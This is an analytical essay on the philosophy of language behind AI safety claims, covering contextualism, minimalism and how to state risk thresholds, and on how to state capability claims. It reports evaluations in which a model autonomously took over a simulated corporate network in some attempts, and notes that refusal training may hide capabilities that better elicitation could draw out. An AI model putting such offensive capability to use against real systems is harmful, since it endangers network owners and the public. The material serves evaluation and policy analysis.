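Deciding how much risk is tolerable doesn't settle which harms to count. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) asks what an engineered object is supposed to be safe against. If a bridge collapses, people blame the engineers who designed it. But people also climb on bridges, throw things from them at passing boats and commit crimes in their dark corners, and engineers have not traditionally had to answer for most of that. AI safety frameworks tend to start with misuse, and their cybersecurity and biology thresholds largely concern what someone with bad intentions could do with a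 model that works perfectly. A bridge engineer and an AI developer who both call their product "safe" may therefore be excluding quite different kinds of harm.

Hansson also argues that safety can't just mean low estimated risk, because the estimate may be wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and a risk analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, since a mistake in the calculation could be disastrous. So a checker who is told that the estimated risk is below some level should also ask how much confidence the estimate deserves and what protects people if it is wrong.

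### Completing the sentence

An absolutist can accept all of this and still hold that safety claims are true or false outright. On this reply, the engineers have shown that "M is safe" leaves something out, so the remedy is to put it in. Someone who names the product, the people who will use it, the harm, the level of risk and the period gets a sentence like this invented one:

With its public-release safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of materially helping anyone kill more than 50 people during 2027.

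A regulator and a salesperson could disagree about whether this is true, but their different purposes couldn't make them both right, because the purposes that matter are already in the sentence. Likewise, if the ladder is "long enough to reach a sill three metres up", that is true for both the roofer and the painter.

This reply is stronger than Unger's position, and it depends on distinguishing relational properties from relative truth. A relational property is one that a thing has only with respect to something else. For example, chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to humans in the amounts people normally eat. The truth of these statements does not depend on who is judging, so a dog owner and a chemist without pets should accept both.

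On this account, safety works the same way, including the part that depends on a society's values. Suppose a car from 1950 has no seat belts and was safe by the standards of its time. A driver today can agree with that and add that the car is unsafe by the standards of 2026. A driver from 1950 who learned about the later standards could agree with both claims. Truth itself would be relative only if the same completed claim were true as judged by one driver and false as judged by the other.

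The reply has a drawback. Because the invented sentence gives a number instead of using the word "tolerable", it no longer claims that the risk is acceptable, and readers have to decide for themselves whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough. If the author adds "which is a tolerable risk", the sentence again depends on somebody's values, and a complete version would have to name whose.

The probability is also hard to treat as a plain fact about the world. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues that every evaluation of risk in a real social and technical setting is an estimate with some uncertainty about the facts, so a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach. He proposes an intersubjective concept instead, one that people can share, as the closest available to an objective one. A model that is a few weeks old has no long record showing how often it causes disasters, so two careful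 evaluators with different evidence may give different probabilities. The absolutist can respond by including the evidence in the claim, as in "on the results in the system card, the estimated chance is below 1 in 1,000". Everyone can accept or reject that claim outright, but it is about an estimate, so it can remain true even if the model causes a disaster.

The reply also doesn't settle what the short sentence means. A company that publishes "M is safe" hasn't written the long version and may never have thought about the period or the level of risk. If the short sentence stands for a long one that readers have to work out, context decides what the company asserted, as the contextualist holds. If the short sentence doesn't stand for a long one, the absolutist has given good advice about how to write such claims but still has to explain what the published ones mean.

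### The minimal proposition

Semantic minimalists offer such an account without lengthening the sentence. The main statements of the view are Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore's *Insensitive Semantics* (2005) and Emma Borg's *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and *Pursuing Meaning* (2012). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity*, minimalists agree that word meanings and grammar give a sentence a complete content that is true or false. Context supplies values only for tense and a short list of expressions such as "I", "that", "here" and "now", which Cappelen and Lepore call the Basic Set.

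"Tall" and "ready" are not in Cappelen and Lepore's Basic Set of context-sensitive expressions, and a minimalist has no obvious reason to add "safe". So "M is safe" expresses the same proposition in a lab meeting, a launch post and a courtroom, namely that M is safe. Cappelen and Lepore would say that this proposition is true if and only if M is safe, and they think a theory of meaning need not include more than that. What being safe consists in is a question for metaphysics, and whether M is safe is a question for people who test models. A minimalist can therefore accept Unger's strict standard, reject it, or have no opinion.

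On Borg's view, "ready" always stands for a relation between a person and something the person is ready for. When a speaker leaves out the second part, grammar supplies "something", so "Mary is ready" means that Mary is ready for something. Borg accepts that this is almost trivially true. If "safe" worked in the same way, "M is safe" would mean that M is safe for some use, and the unguarded version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested would count as safe even if its only safe use were proofreading shopping lists. On Unger's standard, by contrast, the sentence is false unless M is safe in every use.

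Minimalists accept that speakers convey more than the minimal proposition. Cappelen and Lepore combine minimalism with speech-act pluralism, the view that a single utterance asserts many propositions at once. On this view, if Mary looks into the fridge and says "There are no beers," she asserts that there are none in the fridge. She also asserts the minimal proposition that there are none anywhere, even though she would deny it. Similarly, a company that publishes "M is safe" in a launch post asserts the minimal proposition and probably also that M is safe for ordinary customers with its safeguards on. The company always asserts the minimal proposition, and context helps determine what else it asserts.

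### Two labs and a reporter

Cappelen and Lepore propose tests for deciding which words belong in the Basic Set. One is whether a reporter in a different situation can repeat a speaker's words. If Anna says on 2 July, "Yesterday I was not ready," Mary can't report the next day, "Anna said that yesterday I was not ready." "I" and "yesterday" would pick out the wrong person and the wrong day, so they are context-sensitive. Mary can repeat "ready" unchanged, so by this test it is not context-sensitive.

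Suppose a lab has given an unguarded model to 300 of its own researchers on an isolated network and tells its board, "Our model is safe." A second lab, about to release a different model to the public, tells journalists, "Our model is safe." A reporter writes, "Both labs said that their models are safe." The reporter has to change "our" to "their" but can keep "safe," and the report sounds true. By this test, "our" is context-sensitive and "safe" is not, so the labs said the same thing about their respective models.

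The result is less decisive than it looks. Defenders of context-sensitivity can read the report as meaning that each lab called its model safe for the purpose it had in mind, which is true even though the purposes differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis of this kind for "ready", due to Jason Stanley and to Cappelen and John Hawthorne. It also considers a reporter who is mistaken about what the speaker had in mind. Suppose our reporter wrongly believes that the first lab was talking about a public release. A minimalist will still count the report as true, and a contextualist will doubt it, so the test depends on intuitions that the two sides don't share.

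Another of Cappelen and Lepore's tests, on collective descriptions, seems to give the opposite result. The test is whether two separate descriptions can be merged into one. Here, that means whether we can conclude that both models are safe, given that each lab was right in its own setting. That conclusion would badly mislead someone choosing a model for a school, since the first model is safe only because 300 trained people use it behind a locked door. The minimalist can reply that the school is misled by a further proposition, that both models are safe for schools, which neither lab asserted. That reply is consistent, but it leaves the sentence on which the labs agree useless to the school.

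### Incomplete sentences and unintended assertions

The most common objection to minimalism is that many sentences aren't complete enough to be true or false. Most people who are told only that Anna is ready can't judge whether this is true until they hear what she is supposed to be ready for. Someone who hears "M is safe" and asks "for whom?" is reacting the same way. Cappelen and Lepore reply that people's inability to judge a sentence is a fact about their psychology and doesn't show that there is no property of being ready. Borg thinks such a sentence is complete but tells people so little that they wait to hear more.

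Both replies may be right about language, but each creates a problem for anyone checking a report. On Cappelen and Lepore's view, the company has asserted a definite proposition that perhaps nobody knows how to check, while on Borg's view the proposition is easy to check but nearly always true.

Another objection is that speakers don't mean the minimal proposition. Mary would be surprised to learn that she had asserted that there was no beer anywhere in the world. Cappelen and Lepore accept this and hold that people can sincerely assert something without believing it or knowing that they have asserted it. That is hard to reconcile with holding people responsible for what they assert. If Unger is right about "safe", every engineer who has signed off a product that is safe by ordinary standards has asserted a falsehood, yet no one would think of disciplining them for it.

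Minimalists and contextualists usually argue about whether a sentence has a truth-evaluable content, one that can be true or false, without rich help from context. Fisher (2019), in *Reassessing truth-evaluability in the Minimalism-Contextualism debate*, thinks this is the wrong question and asks instead in how many possible situations a content must be true or false to count as truth-evaluable. Hardly anyone requires all of them, and the most liberal standard requires only one. By that standard, even "She is American" qualifies without any context to identify the woman, because it would be false in a situation with no American women.

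Fisher tries four stricter standards and rejects them all:

- Requiring a content to be true in at least one possible situation would exclude contradictions, which everyone regards as false.
- Requiring a verdict in many or most situations means choosing an arbitrary number, and may make no sense if there are infinitely many.
- Requiring verdicts that match what speakers intuitively mean brings in facts about the meanings of particular words, which can be argued for separately.
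- Requiring a verdict in the actual world would let in "She is demoniac", since there are no demons, while excluding "She is American".

Fisher concludes that the minimal contents do exist, and that the real dispute is about what use they are.

Charles Travis, whom Fisher takes as the representative of radical contextualism, holds that a word such as "round" has no fixed application until someone uses it on an occasion. A squash ball may count as round even while a wall is flattening it, depending on why someone is asking. For a model M, this suggests that "M is safe" by itself means only that M is safe on some understanding of "safe". That is still a content on Fisher's liberal standard, because it would be false of a model that was unsafe on every understanding anyone could reasonably have, but it excludes very little.

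### What a report's author would answer for

If minimal propositions exist but communicate little, they may still matter when readers have lost the context. Minimalists regard them as fallback contents, which people can grasp from their knowledge of the language when they don't know what the speaker had in mind. Fisher tentatively suggests that a still thinner content, which leaves out even the referent of "she", might be what we hold speakers liable for in some situations, but admits that the idea needs much more argument. Published safety claims often lose their context, as when a journalist quotes one line from a long system card or a plaintiff's lawyer puts it on a slide.

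Suppose a court held the first lab to the minimal proposition that its model is safe, after someone outside had quoted the statement to its board. The outcome would depend on what "safe" means. On Unger's standard the lab would lose, as would every other lab. On a Borg-style reading it would win by showing that the model was safe for something. Cappelen and Lepore would leave it to metaphysicians to say what being safe consists in. None of these outcomes depends on whether the lab was careless.

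Speech-act pluralism gives a more sensible result. Whoever makes a statement is also responsible for the further propositions it was used to assert, so the second lab, which spoke to journalists about a release, has to defend "safe for the public" and can't fall back on "safe for something". But the proposition that matters here depends on the audience and the occasion, and a court would have to identify it from the same evidence a contextualist would use.

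The minimal proposition captures more of what an author means when the sentence spells out more. "Our model found a previously unknown flaw in the browser we tested on 12 August" leaves little unstated. Once we know who "our" refers to and when the sentence was written, the minimal content is close to what any reader would take the author to mean, so quoting it out of context can't mislead readers much. The same is true of the invented sentence about Astra in 2027, apart from the word "materially".

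OpenAI's statement about what its safeguards on GPT-5.6 were meant to achieve is at the other end. On a minimal reading, it is false only if OpenAI added no safeguards or added them for some other reason. A reader who takes it to mean more, for instance that the remaining risk was low enough for a public release, has to infer this from its appearance in the system card published with the release.

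## Reading the claim relative to purpose and context: contextualism

Contextualists think that what a sentence asserts, and so whether it is true, depends on the context in which someone uses it. On this view, "safe" is a little like "here". If a lab calls a model safe before an internal trial and again before a public release, it has made two claims, and the first can be true while the second is false. Readers usually take a safety statement in a launch document to be about the launch, and contextualists think this is part of what the company asserted rather than something readers add.

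Contextualism suits conversations about ladders and knives, where the speaker and listener can each see what the other is doing. It is harder to apply to a document that thousands of people read for different reasons.

### Lewis on keeping score

*Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) compares a conversation to a game of baseball. What a player may do depends on the score at that moment. A batter may walk to first base after four badly aimed pitches, for example, but not after three. The score of a conversation includes what people are taking for granted, which cat they mean by "the cat" and how precisely they are speaking, and whether a sentence is true can depend on these things.

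In baseball, a batter who walks after three bad pitches has broken the rules, and his walking doesn't change the count to four. But the score of a conversation tends to change so that what someone has just said counts as correct. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation. If someone says that all Fred's children are asleep and nobody objects, everyone present now takes it for granted that Fred has children.

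Standards of precision follow the same rule. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for some purposes and not for others. If you say that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, you have lowered the standard, and "France is hexagonal" becomes acceptable too. Denying that Italy is boot-shaped and pointing out the differences raises the standard, and "France is hexagonal" is then far from true enough.

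Lewis uses this rule to reply to Unger. He agrees that nothing can be flatter than something flat. But "The desk is flatter than the pavement", said under a raised standard, doesn't conflict with "The pavement is flat", said under the earlier one, just as "It is afternoon", said in the afternoon, doesn't conflict with "It is morning", said in the morning.

On this account, the spokesman who says "it is safe" and then backs away from it when someone asks about an unlikely misuse can be right both times. Lewis noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall, which makes the person who raised them seem to have won the argument. He didn't know why standards behave this way, but he saw no reason to trust that impression, since "it is no fault in a context that we can move out of it."

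The defence works only if the question changed the standard. If everyone already had that misuse in mind, and the testers had overlooked a weakness, the spokesman's first statement was false when he made it. Someone checking the claim therefore has to find out what the context was before the question came up.

Lewis treated "can" in the same way. When people talk about what someone can do, they usually ignore many possibilities, and the context determines which. In his example, an elected official says he must either destroy some evidence or claim that he acted to stop Communism, and asks what else he can do. Lewis replies that the official could put the public interest first for once. The official had been ignoring any option that would end his career, and once Lewis mentions this one, "I can't do that" is false. This also deals with the absolutist's problem of the program that picks its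 words at random. In any ordinary conversation people ignore such an unlikely fluke, so "the program can't write an exploit" is true there.

### How the context gets into the claim

Contextualists disagree about how context adds unstated content to a claim. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Szabó gave a conservative answer in 2000. Someone who says "Every bottle is empty" after a party means only certain bottles, such as those in the flat. On their account, the noun "bottle" comes with an unpronounced variable, and the context supplies this restriction as its value. Part of the evidence is that the restriction can change within a single sentence. "In every room, every bottle is in the corner" means that each room's bottles are in that room's corner, as one would expect if the grammar had a variable for "every room" to control. Ruffino, in *Context and Quantifier Domain*, argues that Stanley and Szabó's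 case is not conclusive, either for their account or against its rivals.

"Safe" seems to behave similarly. "Every hospital bought a model that was safe" most naturally means that each hospital's model was safe for that hospital's patients. If "safe" has silent variables for the people and the use, then a developer who publishes "M is safe" has left both unstated, and a checker can ask for whom and for what use M is safe.

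François Recanati's truth-conditional pragmatics gives context a larger role. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, views like his reject Paul Grice's principle that every part of what a speaker says must correspond to some part of the sentence. Filling in who "I" refers to respects this principle, because the meaning of "I" requires a speaker. But a child who points at a statue and says "That's a lion" means that it is a stone lion, and nothing in the meaning of "lion" requires a material to be filled in. Recanati thinks that context can adjust the meaning of a word in this way and that the result is part of what the speaker says. Critics worry that this gives context too much freedom. If context can add anything, a company could insist that by "safe" it had always meant "safe unless someone tries hard to misuse the system".

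Travis (1996) defends the most radical version, which the squash ball illustrated, in *Meaning's Role in Truth*. In his best-known example, Pia thinks that leaves ought to be green, so she paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. She then says that the leaves are green, which is true. Later, a botanist friend asks for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green, and this time her statement is false, although neither the leaves nor the meaning of "green" has changed.

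The difference between Travis and the other two matters when designing a reporting form. If "safe" has a few silent variables, a form with a box for each one would settle what a developer had asserted. If Travis is right, no form could do this for every occasion. A developer might write "safe for use by our employees" and then face a dispute over whether a contractor working from home for a week counts as an employee. The form would still be useful, because it would settle most of the questions people are likely to ask.

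In *Shifting Sands*, Delia Graff (2000), who later published as Delia Graff Fara, analyses "That car is expensive" as meaning that the car costs significantly more than is typical. What counts as significant depends partly on people's interests, so a car can become expensive or stop being expensive as those interests change, even if its price and the property that "expensive" expresses stay the same. If "safe" works this way, a company could repeat a true claim about the same model six months later and be wrong, because people had come to care more about the harm. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises both this account and accounts on which a word's content shifts as a speaker works through a series of borderline cases.

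Graff also shows that a purpose can make a vague cut-off sharp. If Smith wants to make coffee, it is hard to believe that one grain of coffee could make the difference between having enough and not having enough. If he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance with a stack of twenty quarters on the other pan, one grain might well make the difference. Similarly, "low enough risk to reassure parents" has no sharp cut-off, but "low enough risk for the insurer to pay" has one if the policy states a number.

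### A truth condition for "M is safe"

Whichever account is right, a contextualist can write the truth condition like this:

"M is safe" is true in context c if and only if R(M, H_c, U_c) ≤ t_c

Here H_c stands for the hazards that matter in c, U_c for the use people in c assume, and t_c for the highest level of risk they tolerate. R is the risk that M poses from those hazards under that use. As with "tall", the context supplies the standard, but with "safe" it also affects the measurement, because it determines which hazards to count and which use to consider.

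Take an invented model. In internal use, its probability of causing severe harm in a year is one in a million. After a public release it would be one in a thousand. Suppose that people tolerate one in ten thousand in both settings. "M is safe" is then true when the lab says it about the internal trial, since the risk is a hundred times lower than the limit, and false when the lab says it about the release, since the risk is ten times higher. The model is the same in both cases. If we change only the tolerated level, the verdicts change as follows:

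| Tolerated yearly probability | "M is safe", about internal use | "M is safe", about public release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | True | True |
| 1 in 10,000 | True | False |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | False | False |

In every row, M is safer in internal use than in public release, so the comparison does not depend on which row is chosen. A developer and a critic could agree on both probabilities and still choose different rows, and no further test of the model would settle which row is right.

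Changing which hazards are considered can also reverse a verdict. Suppose that the risk of one in a thousand after release consists of 95 in 100,000 from cyberattacks and 5 in 100,000 from biological misuse. An evaluator that deals only with biology can correctly report that the released model is safe, because 5 in 100,000 is below the limit of 10 in 100,000. A reader who assumes the report covers every hazard will wrongly conclude that the total risk is below the limit.

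With these values filled in, the claim is much the same as the absolutist's completed version, so the two views disagree only about claims that leave the values out.

### Safety as a property of the model

The formula can't be evaluated for M until someone specifies a use and a tolerated level. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a closely related conclusion, that safety is not a property of a model. In one of their examples, a marketer and a fraudster could ask for a persuasive email in the same words and get the same text. The harm comes from what the fraudster does with it afterwards, and examining the model more closely wouldn't reveal which of them was asking.

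Researchers came to a similar view in February 2025 at a US National Science Foundation workshop at the University of Pennsylvania. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants who discussed how to define safety found no single concise definition but agreed that safety depends on context. The same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. A robot that spills water in a lab does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance, and one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous cars that all make the same mistake.

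These examples are not enough to support contextualism about the word "safe". An absolutist can accept that a robot poses more risk in one building than in another, just as chocolate is more dangerous to a dog than to its owner. The workshop's evidence about meaning is that different fields use "safety" differently. Among programming language designers, it can mean type safety, a guarantee against certain errors in handling data. In generative AI it can mean the absence of hallucinations (made-up answers), and in autonomous aircraft it can mean avoiding collisions. These speakers are counting different hazards, which is what H_c represents, although one could also say that "safety" has several technical senses.

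Alur and colleagues also point out that safety isn't always a single quantity, because its goals can conflict or resist comparison. The formula above adds all the hazards together. A version that keeps them apart, as Sassoon's account of "safe" does, would give each hazard h its own limit:

"M is safe" is true in c if and only if, for every h in H_c, R(M, h, U_c) ≤ t_c(h)

Suppose that people would tolerate a risk of 100 in 100,000 from cyberattacks, because most of the damage is repairable, but only 1 in 100,000 from biological misuse. The released model's risk is 95 in 100,000 for cyberattacks, which is within the limit, and 5 in 100,000 for biological misuse, which is above it, so the model is not safe.

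Safety frameworks still have a good reason to assign levels to models. A developer can control who uses its product, but a thief who copies the model gets its capabilities without those controls. In the invented example, the internal risk of one in a million might have been calculated on the assumption that nobody steals the model. If the yearly chance of a theft is 1 in 500, and a stolen model would lead to severe harm that year in one case out of ten, theft alone adds a risk of 1 in 5,000. That is twice the tolerated level, so the claim that M is safe in internal use is false. This is compatible with context-dependence, but the checker has to ask whether "internal use" covers only what the developer intends or everything that might happen to a model kept inside the company.

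### One sentence and many readers

So far c has been a single context, but a system card has an author and many readers. If the author's context counts, the claim has a definite truth condition, because the company presumably knows which use it was assuming. But readers can't check an assumption the company kept to itself, and the company might later misremember what it assumed. Graff's account of "expensive" raises the same problem. She calls whose interests matter "a delicate question" and says she will try to ignore it.

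If the claim's truth depends on each reader's context, the claim may be true for a bank and false for a school. The company then couldn't know what it had asserted until it learned who was reading. It would also be hard to explain how the bank and the school could disagree.

If a safety framework defines "High", the claim "meets the High threshold" has the same standard for every reader, whatever the reader wants to know. But Lewis's baseball comparison shows two ways to understand a company's verdict under such a framework. On the first, the rules determine the score, so a scoreboard can be wrong. On the second, the score is whatever an authoritative scoreboard displays, so the scoreboard can't be wrong, though people can blame whoever runs it if the display doesn't match the play as it should. Lewis thought both were reasonable accounts of baseball. If OpenAI's determinations are rulings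 and not findings, they work like the scoreboard that can't be wrong. Outside testing could then show that OpenAI had made a determination badly, but not that the determination was false.

Frameworks help less with "safe" in a launch post, or with OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize", which leaves readers to supply a value for t_c. The context may not settle which value applies.

King (2024), in *Précis of felicitous underspecification*, discusses cases where a word, such as a gradable adjective or "ready", needs a value from context but the context doesn't provide a definite one. His main example is a remark he made while surfing with a friend, Glenn. Some surfers in an ill-defined group nearby were getting incredible rides, and King said, "Those guys are good." Nothing settled exactly which surfers he meant, and several overlapping groups fitted equally well, yet Glenn found the remark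 perfectly acceptable. King contrasts this with saying "He is smart" when no man is under discussion, which isn't acceptable at all.

In *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, Speaks (2024) states the resulting puzzle of how a word with no single value can contribute anything to a conversation. Buchanan (2024) sets out King's answer in *Felicitous Underspecification*, a review of King's book. On King's account, listeners combine the candidate values in whatever way suits the question they are discussing, and accept the weakest combination that helps answer it, as long as no stronger one answers it better.

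Suppose "M is safe" could mean either that M is safe for ordinary chat or that it is safe when connected to a company's own systems. If the question is whether anyone at all can use M safely, it is enough to accept that at least one reading is true. If a customer is asking which of two planned projects can go ahead, accepting both readings answers the question better, so under King's rule the customer should accept both. Two readers could therefore follow the same rule and form different beliefs from the same launch post. King was describing people who share a conversation, which most readers of a launch post do not.

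King also sets two conditions on the range of candidates. The speaker must intend that range, and a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knows what the parties take for granted must be able to recognise that intention. Buchanan calls the second condition a "due diligence" clause. Applied to a safety report, it would prevent a company from relying on a private assumption, because a reasonable reader couldn't have recognised it.

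Buchanan has doubts about the rest of the account. He argues that a reading can't be what the speaker asserted just because it would answer the listener's question, since what is asserted depends on the speaker's intentions. He finds the rule more plausible as guidance about what a listener may reasonably take the speaker to have asserted, absent a special reason to think otherwise. He also asks why, if there are fifteen candidates, a listener should accept all fifteen and not just the first twelve. *Metasemantics, context, and felicitous underspecification* (2024) also challenges both King's reliance on intentions and the role he gives to the rule.

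Buchanan thinks speakers leave the value open because they can't reasonably expect listeners to pick out one candidate from the words alone. A company that uses "safe" when writing for the whole public is in that position. In King's example this did no harm, because it hardly mattered to Glenn whether a particular surfer at the edge of the group was included. It can matter a great deal when the risk is one in a million on one reading and one in a thousand on another, and the company can fix this by naming the uses.

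### How people judge such sentences

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about stories like Pia's, but some of their claims have experimental support. Nat Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla reported in 2013 that changing the context changed whether people judged sentences containing "black", "beige", "green" and "red" to be true. This is evidence that the intuitions behind Travis's examples aren't peculiar to philosophers. It doesn't show which version of contextualism is right, and a minimalist can reply that the participants were judging what the speaker conveyed rather than what the sentence literally said.

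*Color Adjectives, Standards and Thresholds* (Hansen and Chemla 2015) reports two experiments on how people set the standard for an adjective. One examined which inferences people accept. In a typical test of this kind, people judge whether something that is more spotted than another thing must itself be spotted. The other experiment gave people instructions such as "Please click on the red alien", where "the" implies that exactly one thing fits the description. With an adjective like "tall", people can usually make this true by moving the standard until only the taller of two things counts as tall. This is a simple case of Lewis's accommodation.

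When the question was how much of a thing had a colour, participants fell into roughly three groups. Some treated a small amount as enough, some put the standard in the middle of the scale, and some put it near the top. For "tall" and "wide", participants did not always accommodate. If both things were very short, they refused to pick out the taller one as "the tall one", and they differed over how short was too short.

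If people looking at the same pictures apply three standards to "red", a developer shouldn't expect its readers to supply a single standard for "safe", which also depends on their values. This extrapolates from colours and sizes, though, and judgements of risk may not follow the same pattern. The refusals suggest that people will accommodate a speaker only up to a point. By analogy, they may refuse to call the less dangerous of two very dangerous models "the safe one", even when the speaker clearly needs them to.

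### Choosing an easy context

If context sets the standard, a developer might make its claim true by choosing an easy standard. The invented model M is unsafe for public release if the tolerable risk is one in ten thousand. Its developer could declare that one in a hundred is tolerable, count only biological hazards, or assume that nobody will steal the model. Any of these might help make "M is safe" true in some context.

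Lewis's own examples make the worry more pressing. He imagines a master who controls what a slave is permitted to do. When the master says that something is permissible, the boundary of what is permitted moves to make his statement true. A company that writes the standard, applies it and announces the result can look uncomfortably like this master. Ordinary accommodation might also help the company, because if it says "safe" and nobody objects, the standard may drop to make the statement true.

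However, Lewis restricts both kinds of shift. The master's words have effect only because the slave, for whatever reason, is willing to be under his control. A company may decide what its own staff can do with a model, but it has no such authority over how much risk the public will tolerate. Accommodation also requires the other participants to go along with what a speaker says. Readers of a press release have no turn to object, so their silence isn't good evidence that they have accepted a lower standard.

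Contextualists can also require that the purpose be public and that the developer set it beforehand. The theory of meaning gives some support to the publicity requirement, since on King's account a reasonable hearer must be able to recognise what the speaker intends. It gives much less support to the timing requirement. People often clarify a purpose after they speak, as when a cook explains that a knife was clean enough for vegetables, and we usually accept this. For safety reports, the timing requirement is better defended as a rule of reporting, like the number of bad pitches needed for a walk in baseball, which isn't changed afterwards to suit the batter.

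The rule still doesn't prevent a developer from setting a lax standard in advance. A company could announce a year before testing that it will tolerate a one in a hundred chance of severe harm per year, then release the hypothetical model and truthfully call it safe by that standard. If ten developers did the same with models that each had exactly that risk, all ten claims would be true, but the chance that at least one model would cause severe harm in a given year would be nearly 10%, assuming the risks were independent.

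This is a serious limitation, but publishing the value makes the fault easy to find. Someone who thinks 1 in 100 is far too high can say so without arguing that the developer's claim is false. The rule also applies to the developer's critics, who could otherwise refute any safety claim by raising the standard, as Unger did. To show that the claim is false, a critic has to use the published values, for instance by producing evidence that the real risk after release is 1 in 50.

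## Setting the success rate, elicitation and scoring behind a capability claim

A claim that a model is safe should state the hazards, the use and the tolerated risk. A claim that a model *can* do something, such as take over a company's network, should instead state how often it succeeds, how hard the testers worked to get its best performance, and what they counted as success. In September 2026, OpenAI published two conditions for its Critical cybersecurity threshold. Both begin with "The model can", and neither specifies any of these.

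### Succeeding if it tried

An old idea in philosophy is that a person who would do something if they tried is able to do it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. In their sense, a model tries to do X when its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

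They explain the need for each part of this with a man who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so he has to succeed reliably. If the room is dark he may do badly without having lost his skill, so the test has to allow for better conditions. And if he saw all the vases beforehand and memorised the labels, his perfect score shows a good memory and no eye for forgeries. Put together, the account is:

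M can do X if and only if, under some conditions, M reliably does X whenever it tries to do X

For a language model, the conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings that control how it picks tokens. To find out whether a model is trying, an evaluator can change the input and see how the output changes. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. It answers 57, which is correct. If the evaluator changes 34 to 35, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model that is following the instruction will still answer 57. Rewording the question without changing the numbers should make no difference to a model that is adding. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail such checks and counts successes among the rest.

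Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, not how well it does when it tries. On their account, a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one.

The account has trouble with a model whose training ensures that no prompt could ever get it to try. The model might still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to X be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of taking it. In practice, evaluators rarely know that nobody can get a model to try, only that nobody has done so yet. Harding and Sharadin note that if a little further training brings a behaviour back, that is indirect evidence that the model had the ability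 all along.

### Three readings of "can"

"Reliably" still needs a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, supplies one by considering the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. The task is within the model's capability only if that probability is at least δ, a bound chosen to exclude lucky guesses. If we write p(M, X, B) for the probability that model M does task X under conditions B, "M can do X" has at least three readings:

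- M succeeds at least once. This requires only that p(M, X, B) > 0, and a single success proves it.
- M succeeds at a stated rate under the conditions the testers used, so p(M, X, B) ≥ δ.
- M would succeed at that rate with better elicitation, so p(M, X, B′) ≥ δ for some conditions B′ that a skilled user could set up.

These readings give different answers for a result that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test of Anthropic's model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on the network takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack, did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

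"Mythos Preview can take over this network" is therefore true if one success is enough. If the claim requires a certain success rate, then taking the ten attempts at face value, it is true for a required rate of 30% or less and false for 50%. The model might also reach 50% with better elicitation. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI expected it to continue improving with more tokens.

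AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once it has access to the network. "At least" allows for the possibility that better elicitation might show more capability. AISI also limited its claim to this kind of target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar form of claim, that a model has a capability over a stated domain of inputs. It also distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. Three successes in ten attempts on one network are good evidence that this capability is partly present. To show that it is robustly present, AISI would need a higher success rate across a variety of networks.

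Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one. Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", an AISI simulated network that focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar example to separate competence from performance, in which a child fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording confused her.

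In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint may have gained this ability from further training, so the result doesn't show that testers failed to draw it out of the April version. "Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower" could have been true in April and false in May, which is why the claim has to identify the checkpoint.

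### Which success rate to require

The right success rate for a capability claim depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose that each attempt on "The Last Ones" has an independent 30% chance of success. Someone who can keep trying will succeed after about three attempts on average, and has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A security firm hired to test a client's network once would fail 70% of the time. The two could reasonably disagree about whether the model can do the job. The 97% figure would be too high for a real network if failed attempts alerted the defenders.

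The best-known measure that builds in a success rate comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. Task length is the time human experts take, not the time the model spends. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times experts on its tasks, has the model attempt them, fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

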